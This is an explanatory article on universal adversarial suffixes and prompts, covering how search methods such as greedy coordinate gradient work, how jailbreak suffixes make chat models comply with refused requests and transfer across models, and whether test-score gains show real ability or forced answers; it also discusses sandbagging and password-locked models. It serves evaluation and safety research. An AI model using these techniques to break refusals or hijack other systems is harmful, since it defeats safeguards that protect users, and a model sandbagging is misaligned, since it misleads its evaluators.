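# Universal adversarial suffixes for language models: telling real capability elicitation from answer forcing

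## What is a universal adversarial suffix, and why would anyone use one to measure ability?

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string of text, found by automatic search, that changes a language model's output in a chosen direction when added to the end of almost any input. A prefix works the same way but goes before the input. Many of these strings look like nonsense to people. Researchers first used them to attack models, for instance to make a classifier mislabel film reviews or a chatbot comply with requests its developers had trained it to refuse.

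The same kind of search can also raise a model's score on a test. This interests people who evaluate models, because a model often shows less ability on a test than it has. But the higher score is hard to interpret, since the search keeps any string that produces right answers, whether or not the model knows anything about the subject.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. To produce a reply, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation $y$ of $H$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

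$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and a model is frozen when its weights are no longer changed. Prompting a frozen model leaves its weights the same, which makes prompts attractive as a measuring tool. If a new prompt improves the model's answers, further training can't explain the improvement, although the prompt itself still can.

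A search also needs a loss, which is a number used to rank candidate strings. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of some target text $y$ given the input $x$, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A target with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. On a multiple-choice test, the target can be the letter of the right option. The loss then falls whenever that letter becomes more probable, whatever the reason.

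### One string for many inputs

The simplest adversarial suffix suits a single input and may do nothing on the next one. A suffix is universal when one fixed string works on many inputs, including inputs that played no part in the search. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote this down as an average over a dataset. With $s$ for the string, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the target, the search looks for

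$$\arg\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

and approaches it by swapping tokens in $s$ and keeping the swaps that lower the loss. Wallace and colleagues searched on one set of examples and tested on another. Three words in front of positive film reviews cut the accuracy of a sentiment classifier on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

That attack used the same target, "negative", for every review. Raising a test score with a single string is harder, because the right answer is B on one question and D on the next. The target becomes $y(x)$, the right answer to question $x$, and the search requires a set of questions with their answers.

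Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built such a search in *AutoPrompt* to draw out what models had learned. Their models filled in a blank in a sentence, and every input in a task received the same added tokens. On film reviews, RoBERTa reached 91.4% with the automatic prompt, compared with 85.2% with one the researchers wrote by hand. On a test of facts, where the model had to name the missing item at its first attempt, the automatic prompts reached 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. Shin and colleagues took these gains as evidence of knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. That inference assumes that none of the gains came from the search itself, which used labelled examples.

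In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied the method to chat models. Their suffixes made an agreeable opening more probable than a refusal across many different requests. All three works tested models far weaker than those of late 2026, and their success rates don't apply to current systems, but later work still uses their formulation of the search.

### Two ways of scoring a multiple-choice test

Whether a string raises the score depends on how the evaluator gets an answer from the model. The evaluator can let the model write a reply and read off which option it chose. The alternative is option-probability scoring, in which the evaluator lists the options with their letters, ends the prompt where the answer should begin, and compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would have written something else.

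Scoring a model's written answer can give a very different result from scoring the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Suppose a model is asked a multiple-choice question on a sensitive subject and gives probability 0.97 to the word "I", the start of "I can't help with that". It gives 0.012 to B, 0.005 to A, 0.002 to C and 0.001 to D. The written answer is a refusal and gets no marks. Option-probability scoring compares only the four letters, so it records B, and the model gets full marks if B is correct.

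Ranking the answer options by probability gave researchers an answer even when a model's free text was hard to interpret. This was a common problem with early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions poorly, according to *Look at the Text* (2024). Ranking can also detect knowledge in models that decline to answer, which is why Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used it in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The method requires access to the probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used it for models with downloadable weights and scored closed models on their written answers.

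Scoring only the permitted answers produces a score even when the model is about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many readers in a hundred would get it right, with five permitted numbers. In one example, a small model, Qwen3-4B, put nearly all its probability on the letter A, the answer to the quoted question. The five numbers together had a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The scoring program still rescaled these tiny probabilities into a forecast, and across three models of the Qwen3 family such forecasts ranked the reader's success no better than chance.

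Even very small option probabilities can carry information about what a model has stored. Guo and colleagues also tested a setup in which a model judges its own answer, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", which together were typically less than one in ten million. On a set of trivia questions, this comparison ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 86% of the time, where chance gives 50%. But a suffix that works under option-probability scoring only has to reorder the probabilities of four options, which may be very small, and this can leave the written reply unchanged.

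Some tests don't use lettered options. In the cloze format, the evaluator scores the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, and the model never sees the options side by side. The choice of format can affect how models rank. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian models under two plausible setups, one with cloze questions and one with lettered ones, and the two rankings were largely in reverse order. The setups also differed in other ways, such as how they averaged over tasks, so the question format does not account for the whole difference.

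### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Jiang, Xu and colleagues argued in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Asked who developed DirectX, a Microsoft software product, the model BERT ranked Intel first under a hand-written prompt but Microsoft first under a differently worded prompt that the researchers had mined from Wikipedia. The wrong answer to the first prompt was therefore poor evidence that BERT lacked the fact. By combining many prompts, the researchers raised accuracy on a benchmark of such facts from 31.1% to 39.6%.

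If $a(p)$ is the score under prompt $p$, then ability is at least the largest $a(p)$ among the prompts tried so far. An evaluator who wants a tight lower bound should search intensively for high-scoring prompts, and an optimised suffix is the result of a very intensive search.

The inequality holds only if the points come from knowledge. On Jiang and colleagues' own benchmark, a procedure that always gives the most common answer for each type of question scores 22.0% without using any facts about the particular person or place in the question. When the researchers gave rare answers the same weight as common ones, the procedure's score fell to 2.2%.

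A loose bound has practical consequences when the ability is dangerous. Companies and governments decide whether to release a model partly on the basis of such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Elicitation Game*, a study of methods for finding hidden abilities, notes that people have drawn previously unseen abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the methods they used to elicit the ability.

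A model can perform below its ability for several reasons. It may refuse to answer, or it may misread the format, like the models that answered the quoted question instead of giving the requested forecast. Its developer may also have trained it further so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject. It is then called an *unlearned* model, and it is unclear whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to elicit.

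The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Researchers can't reliably tell what a model is holding back when it does this on its own initiative, so they build substitutes such as *password-locked* models, which they train to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used such models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and required that the password contain no information about how to solve the task, since otherwise the password itself could explain the better score. An optimised suffix must meet the same requirement, which is harder because a search with access to the right answers picked every token in it.

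### Elicitation and answer forcing

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing gives 25%. An evaluator adds the same optimised string to every question, without changing the model's weights, and the score rises to 54%. (The figures are rounded from an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on an unlearned model.) What has the evaluator learned about the model?

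On the hopeful reading, called *elicitation*, the string got the model to use knowledge or skill already in its weights. This is a large claim, as a rough calculation shows. If a model can answer a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 30% then means it can answer about 7% of the questions, and 54% means about 39%. On this reading, the model had been concealing or failing to use knowledge of nearly a third of the test.

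The other reading is *answer forcing*, in which the string made the right answers more likely in a way that does not depend on the model knowing, or working out, that they are right. The fraction $k$ may then have stayed at 7%. The score is 54% under both readings, so we cannot use it to tell which is correct. A mixture is also possible, with some of the 24 points coming from knowledge and the rest from answer forcing.

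"Elicitation" is a common term with a fairly stable meaning. Taylor and colleagues use it for techniques that aim to recover a model's true level of ability, whatever had been suppressing it. "Answer forcing" has no settled definition in the literature, and the similar phrase "forced answering" is already used for making a model answer without reasoning first. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that predict news events, uses it this way. The researchers began the model's reply with an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers forced the model to answer early but left the choice of answer to the model, so they could find out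 what it already favoured. A suffix that forces answers interferes with that choice, and can produce a right answer that the model had no grounds to prefer.

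## How is one suffix optimised to work on many inputs?

What a suffix does to a model's answers depends on the loss that the search lowered and on the questions over which it averaged. Suppose an evaluator has $n$ training questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and for each a target $y_i$, the output that the suffix should make more probable. With $d$ for the suffix, the universal search tries to solve

$$\min_{d} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(y_i \mid x_i, d)$$

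where the model reads $x_i$ followed by $d$. This is the objective of Wallace and colleagues with a finite set of inputs and with a target that may change from one input to the next. *LARGO* (2025), which describes an attack on chat models, has the same form: every request in a batch gets the same suffix and its own target reply, and the loss is the mean over the batch.

The alternative is a separate suffix $d_i$ for each input. If every search finds its true minimum, separate suffixes can't do worse on the training inputs than a universal one:

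$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{d_i} \mathcal{L}(y_i \mid x_i, d_i) \;\le\; \min_{d} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(y_i \mid x_i, d)$$

because each $d_i$ is free to equal the universal suffix. For measuring ability they are nearly useless all the same. If the target is the right answer, the search for $d_i$ uses the right answer to question $i$, so it means little when the model then gets question $i$ right. There is also no suffix for question $n+1$, whereas an evaluator can add a universal suffix to a new question unchanged.

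Real searches stop well short of the minimum, so the inequality can fail. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tried both kinds of search on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They tried to turn a correct "yes" about a document into a "no". Averaged over ten collections of documents, separate searches succeeded about a third of the time, while one suffix per collection, found using ten documents, flipped 43% of the documents not used in the search. On patents, separate searches succeeded 30% of the time and the universal suffix 67%. The comparison is loose because the two searches used different documents and different amounts of effort, but an average over several documents may guide a limited search better than a single document does.

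### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The search is hard because tokens are discrete, so a program has to swap whole tokens rather than adjust the suffix gradually towards a lower loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten positions in the suffix, there are about half a million ways to change one token. Choosing just the first swap by scoring them all exactly would take half a million runs of the model for each training question.

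Gradients make it affordable to draw up a shortlist. A model turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient $\nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as those numbers change. If the current token has embedding $e$ and a candidate has embedding $e'$, a linear estimate of the change in loss is

$$(e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

Wallace and colleagues ranked swaps in this way, building on an earlier method called HotFlip. The estimate takes little compute because one gradient serves for every candidate at a position. But it is reliable only for small changes, and the embeddings of two tokens can be far apart, so a swap estimated to change the loss by −0.4 may raise it instead.

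Zou and colleagues therefore used the estimate only to propose swaps and then checked a sample of them exactly. They called the method greedy coordinate gradient search. One round goes as follows:

1. For every training input in use, compute the gradient at each position of the suffix. Limit the length of each gradient, so that no single input dominates, and add them up.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
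3. Draw a random sample of swaps from the shortlists. Each swap changes one token.
4. Run the model on every input in use with each sampled suffix, and add up the losses.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest total and start again.

The published algorithm keeps the best suffix in the sample even if it is slightly worse than the current one, so the loss can go up between rounds. The search starts with one input and adds the next when the suffix succeeds on all those already in use. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising on every input from the start.

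*AutoPrompt*, by Shin and colleagues, is almost the same, except that it picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. This difference had a large effect. With the same number of candidates per round, the newer method made Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, produce an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for *AutoPrompt*.

Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same inputs usually end with different suffixes. A single run that finds no gain is therefore weak evidence that no suffix would raise the score.

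### A worked step

In an example with three training questions, the loss on each is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right letter. After some rounds of search, the suffix has losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5, and there are two possible swaps.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Swap A | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
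| Swap B | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

A search for question 1 alone picks swap A, which cuts the loss on that question from 2.0 to 0.2 but raises it on the other two. The universal search picks swap B, which lowers the loss a little on every question and gives a lower mean loss than swap A.

If swap B had not been in the sample, the universal search would have chosen swap A, because its mean of 1.8 is below 2.0. So the mean can fall even when a suffix does not help on most questions. This risk shrinks as the training set grows, because with a hundred questions, an improvement of 1.8 on one of them lowers the mean by only 0.018.

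A lower loss also need not mean a higher score. In probabilities, swap A gives the right letters 0.82, 0.09 and 0.06, and swap B gives them 0.20, 0.27 and 0.15. If the four letters share all the probability, the right one needs at least 0.25 to come first, so swap A gets exactly one question right and swap B gets at most one. The universal search still chooses swap B, because it compares only losses. Loss and score tend to improve together over many rounds, but an evaluator has to measure the score separately.

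### Mixtures of tokens, and search without gradients

Another family of methods gets round the discreteness by letting the suffix contain blends of tokens during the search. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, gave every token $v$ in the vocabulary an adjustable score $W_{k,v}$ at each position $k$ of the suffix. They turned the scores into weights that add up to one:

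$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + g_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((W_{k,u} + g_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

The model's input at position $k$ is then the average of all token embeddings under these weights. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the scores while the model's parameters stay frozen.

The term $g_{k,v}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, picking the token with the largest noisy score is equivalent to drawing a token at random with probability proportional to $\exp(W_{k,v})$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the blend closer to a single token. Without noise, two tokens with scores 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.99 and 0.01 at $\tau = 0.2$. Soor and colleagues lowered the temperature during the search and took the highest-scoring token at each position at the end. They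 also barred label words from the suffix and corrected the loss for the label prior, which is the model's preference for an answer label before it has seen the question.

The weak point is the last step, because the search optimises a blend that corresponds to no text, and the nearest real tokens may behave differently. When Zou and colleagues tested an older Gumbel-softmax method on Vicuna-7B, its universal suffixes worked on only 4% of the training requests, compared with 100% for greedy coordinate gradient search. Soor and colleagues got better results with their own Gumbel-softmax method, but on a different task and on small models. Their suffix lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B by 17 percentage points on film reviews and by 28 points on deciding whether two sentences mean the same.

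Both families need gradients, and therefore the model's weights, but the third needs only the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of the best suffixes so far, randomly substitutes, inserts, deletes or reorders words in them, and scores each new suffix by the average probability of the target over a batch of training documents. The best ones form the next pool. Because the search has no gradients for estimating which changes are promising, it has to run many trials, though each takes little compute. It may be the only option for outside evaluators, since companies rarely share the weights of their strongest models, but Liu and colleagues' version still requires an interface that returns probabilities.

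### The choice of target

All three families will lower whatever loss they are given. The choice of target determines how much information about the right answers can enter the suffix, and therefore how a later gain can be interpreted.

The simplest target is a *fixed output*, which is the same or nearly the same for every input, such as the label "negative" for every film review or an agreeable opening for every request. Suppose a model refuses to answer test questions, and an evaluator searches for a suffix that makes it begin with "The answer is". The loss does not depend on which option is right, so the search could not have fitted the letter the model writes next, unless the evaluator tried several suffixes and kept the one with the best score. The model may still be guessing, however. On a test with four options, a model that stops refusing and picks letters at random goes from 0% to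 about 25% accuracy.

A suffix can also produce a fixed output in unintended ways. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could make the word "sure" more probable by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They therefore used a target that restated the request, hoping that a model that began this way would continue with the real content, which the loss did not specify.

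Such suffixes seem to do more than force the opening words. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) started the model's reply with the agreeable opening, so the suffix did not have to produce it. Optimised suffixes still made the model comply more often than a meaningless filler suffix did. Optimising a suffix for a few words can therefore produce much wider effects, and an evaluator who knows the loss does not necessarily know all of them.

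The most direct way to raise a score is to use each question's correct answer as the target, as *AutoPrompt* did. Gains from this target are also the hardest to interpret. A suffix can lower the loss by eliciting knowledge the model already has or by favouring a letter that is common among the training answers, and the search selects for low loss either way.

The experiment by Soor and colleagues used this kind of target with the sign reversed, searching for a suffix that made each question's correct label *less* probable. They tested the suffixes on Phi-1.5, another small model, which had scored 73% at deciding whether two sentences mean the same. Three different suffixes each lowered its accuracy by 45.3 points, to about 28%. Switching from "yes" for every pair to "no" for every pair would produce a drop of this size. If that is what happened, the suffixes only changed which label the model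 gave by default and did not make it misjudge the sentences, even though the target was set question by question. A search for higher accuracy can find the same kind of shortcut whenever one label is more common than the others.

A target can also leave out the output entirely and use the model's *internal activity*. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, searched for suffixes that reproduce a chosen pattern of activations. In the mildest case the aim was to make a model answer in German. Akar averaged the difference in activations between German and English examples, which gives a *steering vector*, and added this vector to the model's activations to obtain a target pattern $h^{*}$. The loss for a suffix is then the squared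 distance between its own activations $h$ and that pattern,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(d) = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_i, d) - h^{*}_{\ell,t}(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

summed over several layers $\ell$ and over a few fixed token positions $t$ just before the reply. The search itself is greedy coordinate gradient search with this new loss. For German, the suffix had almost the same effect as the steering vector and carried over well to other prompts and models. For refusals the match was weaker. The model mostly avoided the usual phrases of refusal, but a stricter judge found that it often still had not complied.

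Akar took the target pattern from the same model under steering. An evaluator could instead take it from another model, such as a copy saved before further training suppressed some knowledge. The loss would then contain no answer tokens, which removes the most obvious way for right answers to get into the suffix, but they could still get in through the activations. Just before a model replies, its activations already carry information about the letter it will choose, so if the other model knows the answers, a suffix optimised to match its activations is also partly optimised to match its answers. How much this matters depends on which layers and positions the loss covers, and on whether the evaluator tests on questions that the search never used.

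### How far universality holds across inputs

Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality score as the share of requests in a large set on which it succeeds. This works well in attack research because the model would refuse most of the requests without the suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) excludes requests that the model would not refuse without a suffix from its plots of transfer. On a multiple-choice test, the model gets some questions right without the suffix, so the counterpart of the universality score is the change in accuracy on held-out questions. These are questions used neither to find the suffix nor to choose among suffixes. The change is a net figure, so a gain of ten points might come from twenty points of newly right answers and ten points of newly wrong ones.

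A suffix optimised to produce an agreeable opening can work almost as well on new inputs as on its training inputs. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, it worked on all the training requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it worked on 88% of the training requests and 84% of the new ones. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), which uses a gradient-free search, also reports that suffixes made on ten requests carried over to 80 unseen ones. These suffixes had to produce much the same behaviour every time, so these results don't show how well a suffix would carry over if it had to produce answer B on one question and D on the next.

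A suffix optimised for a single request can also work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma 2, each optimised for one request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. In a smaller comparison of three models, such suffixes worked on an average of 35% of requests with Qwen2.5, 11% with Gemma 2 and 2% with Llama 3.1.

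Optimising one suffix on $n$ requests together takes about as much compute as $n$ separate searches, so Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether joint optimisation was the better use of that compute. They compared one suffix optimised on ten requests with ten suffixes optimised on one request each, and repeated this three times per model. At least one of the ten separate suffixes beat the joint suffix in all three repeats on Qwen2.5, two on Llama 3.1 and none on Gemma 2. But finding the best of the ten means testing them on questions that then no longer count as held out.

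To find out why some suffixes are more universal than others, Ben-Tov and colleagues examined attention, the part of a model that moves information between token positions. They traced the suffixes' effect to the last few tokens before the reply, which the chat program inserts after the user's text. When they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens, previously successful attacks consistently failed. In successful attacks, the suffix supplied an unusually large share of the information reaching the last of these tokens, and the request's own share shrank to very little. The more a suffix dominated, the more universal it tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

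This is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise a test score by the same means. A chat model that has started to comply can still attend to the request while it writes the rest of its reply. Under option-probability scoring, the model writes no further text, and the evaluator reads the answer at the position that such a suffix dominates. A suffix that crowds out the question there may reliably produce one fixed letter, but it can't help the model distinguish a question with answer B from one with answer D. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example of a suffix that works across many inputs regardless of the question. They found it using a question about whether papers were on computer science, and it turned "yes" into "no" for 90–100% of the documents in five other collections, including news texts with a question about sport and patents with a question about chemistry.

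Ball and colleagues have studied in the most detail how suffixes carry over between requests. For each of four small models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests and tried all 10,000 suffixes on the other requests. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. On Llama 3.2, the most resistant of the four models, 552 of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request succeeded in a follow-up with 20 requests.

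When a suffix made for one request was used on others, similarity of meaning between the requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. A far better predictor was how strongly the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the pattern that goes with refusal. So these suffixes worked mainly by weakening a general tendency to refuse, and hardly through the subject of the request. This is encouraging for an evaluator whose model refuses to answer, because the suffix need not contain anything about the subject of the test, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose model answers willingly and gets the questions wrong.

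More optimisation doesn't always make a suffix more universal. In *AnchorRep* (2026), a study of defences against suffix attacks, suffixes that ended the search with a *high* loss on their own request worked on other requests 71% of the time, better than those with a low loss. The proposed explanation is that a long search overfits the suffix to the exact wording of one request. For a test-taking suffix, the training loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop the search. An evaluator needs a separate set of questions to decide this, and must keep them out of the final test too.

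### How far it holds across models

Transfer between models is less dependable. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. Their best-known success rates range from 87% on GPT-3.5 to 2% on Claude 2, both models long since superseded. These rates count a request as a success if *any* of several suffixes worked on it. The best single short suffix reached 47% on GPT-3.5, and this figure fits the definition of a universal suffix. Transfer rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss on the open models was still slowly decreasing.

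Liu and colleagues report that Meade and colleagues later tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. In experiments by Soor and colleagues, a suffix made on Qwen2-1.5B lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy on film reviews by 29 points, more than it lowered Qwen2-1.5B's own accuracy. It lowered TinyLlama's by only 2 points, but TinyLlama had scored just 45% on this two-way choice to begin with, no better than guessing, so it had no real accuracy to lose.

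An evaluator with access to the weights can avoid the problem by searching for a suffix on the model under test. An evaluator without access might instead find a suffix on an open model and use it on the model under test. If the score does not change, the most likely explanation is that the suffix did not transfer, so the evaluator still does not know whether the model has the ability.

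## How can a score rise without the model knowing the answers?

If a suffix raises the score, the evaluator still has to find out how. The possible causes are easiest to see with a model that knows nothing about the subject. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, such a model gets about 25 right by guessing. Any further correct answers must come from the suffix, the search or the test itself.

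### A suffix fitted to a single question

An evaluator who searches for a separate suffix for each question, with the right letter as the target, can raise this model's score to 100%. Four suffixes would be enough, one for each letter, if each always made the model produce its letter. For each question, the evaluator would look up the right letter in the answer key and add the matching suffix, so all the knowledge behind the score would come from the key.

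This only works if a short string can produce whichever letter the evaluator wants. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how often short strings can do something similar. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each one, and searched for a prefix of at most ten tokens that made the target the most probable next token. They ran a separate search for each combination of passage and target. Borrowing a term from control theory, they called a target *reachable* if some prefix made it the most probable next token.

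When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time on each of three models. This result alone is weak evidence about forcing, because a language model often gives the true next token a fairly high probability anyway. The researchers then took targets from the 75 tokens the model ranked as most probable, and at least 85% of these were reachable. For targets drawn from anywhere in the model's ranking, the rate on Falcon-7b was 46%. Among reachable targets, prefix length was almost unrelated to how improbable the token had been, and four or fewer prefix tokens were enough for some of the least probable tokens. All these rates are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prefix that exists.

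The 85% figure is probably the closest guide to exam questions, which Bhargava and colleagues did not test, because the four letters should be among the model's more probable next tokens when a prompt asks for a letter. Option-probability scoring is also easier to satisfy than reachability, because the right letter only has to be more probable than the other three.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer. At each position, such a layer computes a weighted average of contributions from the tokens it attends to. Let $g$ be the total weight on the passage's own tokens before normalisation, and $w$ the largest weight that any one prefix token can get. With $k$ prefix tokens, the prefix's share of the average is then at most

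$$\frac{k\,w}{g + k\,w}$$

If $g = 20$ and $w = 5$, four tokens can make up at most half of the average and sixteen tokens at most 80%. If the passage's own contribution is too far from the target for that share to offset, no prefix of that length can make the layer produce the target. The theorem does not extend to a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations in between, but it shows why a longer string can more easily outweigh the text beside it.

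An evaluator can also fit suffixes to questions by accident, without any search. Suppose the evaluator tries $m$ different suffixes on every question and counts a question as correct if any of them produces the right answer. If the model makes a new random guess each time, the expected score is $1 - 0.75^m$, which is 68% with four suffixes and 94% with ten.

### A push towards one label

A universal suffix can't be tailored to each question's answer, because every question gets the same string. But the string can still push the model towards one letter. If the model answers A every time, its score is the share of questions whose answer is A, which is 25% on a balanced four-option test and could be 28% on an unbalanced one.

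The push need not be total. Suppose the suffix makes the model choose letter $j$ with probability $q_j$ whatever the question, and $\pi_j$ is the share of questions with that answer. The expected score is

$$\sum_{j} q_j\,\pi_j$$

which is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the answers are balanced, every $\pi_j$ is 0.25 and the score is 25% for any choice of $q$.

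Real exams often have slightly more correct answers under some letters than others, so a model's score can rise just because it favours a different letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published from its examinations for judges. The right answer is A on 28.9% of them and D on 21.5%, so a suffix that moved a model from always answering D to always answering A would add about seven points, even if the model knew none of the answers. Ovcharov also gave models the options with the question hidden. On the roughly 8,000 questions used for the main comparison, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Most of that difference can be explained by the model answering A on 92% of the questions, which Ovcharov calculates would earn 28.7% on its own.

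A single suffix can force a model to output a whole sentence, not just a letter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, found suffixes that made Llama-2 give one fixed response, word for word, to an average of 93% of 1,000 ordinary requests. The averages for three other small models were between 81% and 85%. As in the "always A" case, the response is the same whatever the request, so these success rates are no evidence of what the models know.

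When Liu and colleagues replaced their universal suffixes with a neutral note, none of the answers changed, so merely adding text had not caused the switch from "yes" to "no". The suffixes lowered accuracy because "yes" was correct for every document tested. On documents for which "no" is correct, a similar shift toward "no" would raise accuracy.

### Leakage

A prompt can also contain the answer, or a clue to it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers made sure that models lacked knowledge of dangerous biology by removing documents about it from the training data and training the models from scratch. They had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models trained on the filtered data did well when given the relevant abstract, because the prompt contained the answer and their weights did not need to.

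A suffix that looks like nonsense can contain a clue to the answers that is easy to miss. Suppose "Brazil" is the right option on 12 of the 100 questions in a four-option geography test, and the suffix includes the token "Brazil". The model may then favour that option wherever it appears and gain up to nine points, since guessing would already get about three of the twelve right. The search would keep the token because it lowers the loss. On new questions, the benefit disappears unless the same answers recur, and the suffix lowers the score if "Brazil" is usually a wrong option.

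Banning certain words gives partial protection. Soor and colleagues banned label words, and Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule that excluded every word naming the subject of the question. They meant to keep the correct answer from changing, but the rule also removes the most obvious clues. It can't exclude a token that the model associates with an answer for reasons no reader would notice. Separately, a suffix's length limits how many answers it could carry, and this limit is much tighter for one short universal string than for an abstract per question.

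### Regularities in the training questions

Testing on held-out questions removes clues to particular answers, but not patterns that the training and held-out questions share, and these patterns can be strong. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used one part of each benchmark for training and another for testing.

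| Benchmark | Options per question | Chance | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU is a broad test drawn largely from examinations for people. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with additional wrong options written by a language model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the problem worse, because they differ from the right answers in ways a classifier can learn.

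Seeing only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro before training and 18 points higher afterward, because training taught it patterns in the options that also held on new questions. Filtering a benchmark to reduce such shortcuts does not always prevent this. GoldenSwag is a subset of the older HellaSwag benchmark, selected for that purpose. Without further training, a model that sees only the options scores lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training the score was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

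A suffix search would probably pick up less than training does, because a suffix has perhaps ten or twenty tokens, whereas Chandak and colleagues trained a model with about four billion weights. But the search also selects for lower loss. If right answers tend to be more specific than wrong ones, a suffix that makes the model favour specific options will lower the loss on both training and held-out questions.

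### Test-taking shortcuts

The model may not need to learn the pattern from the training questions. Pretraining data include many exams and a lot of advice on passing them, and a suffix may only have to activate a tendency the model already has.

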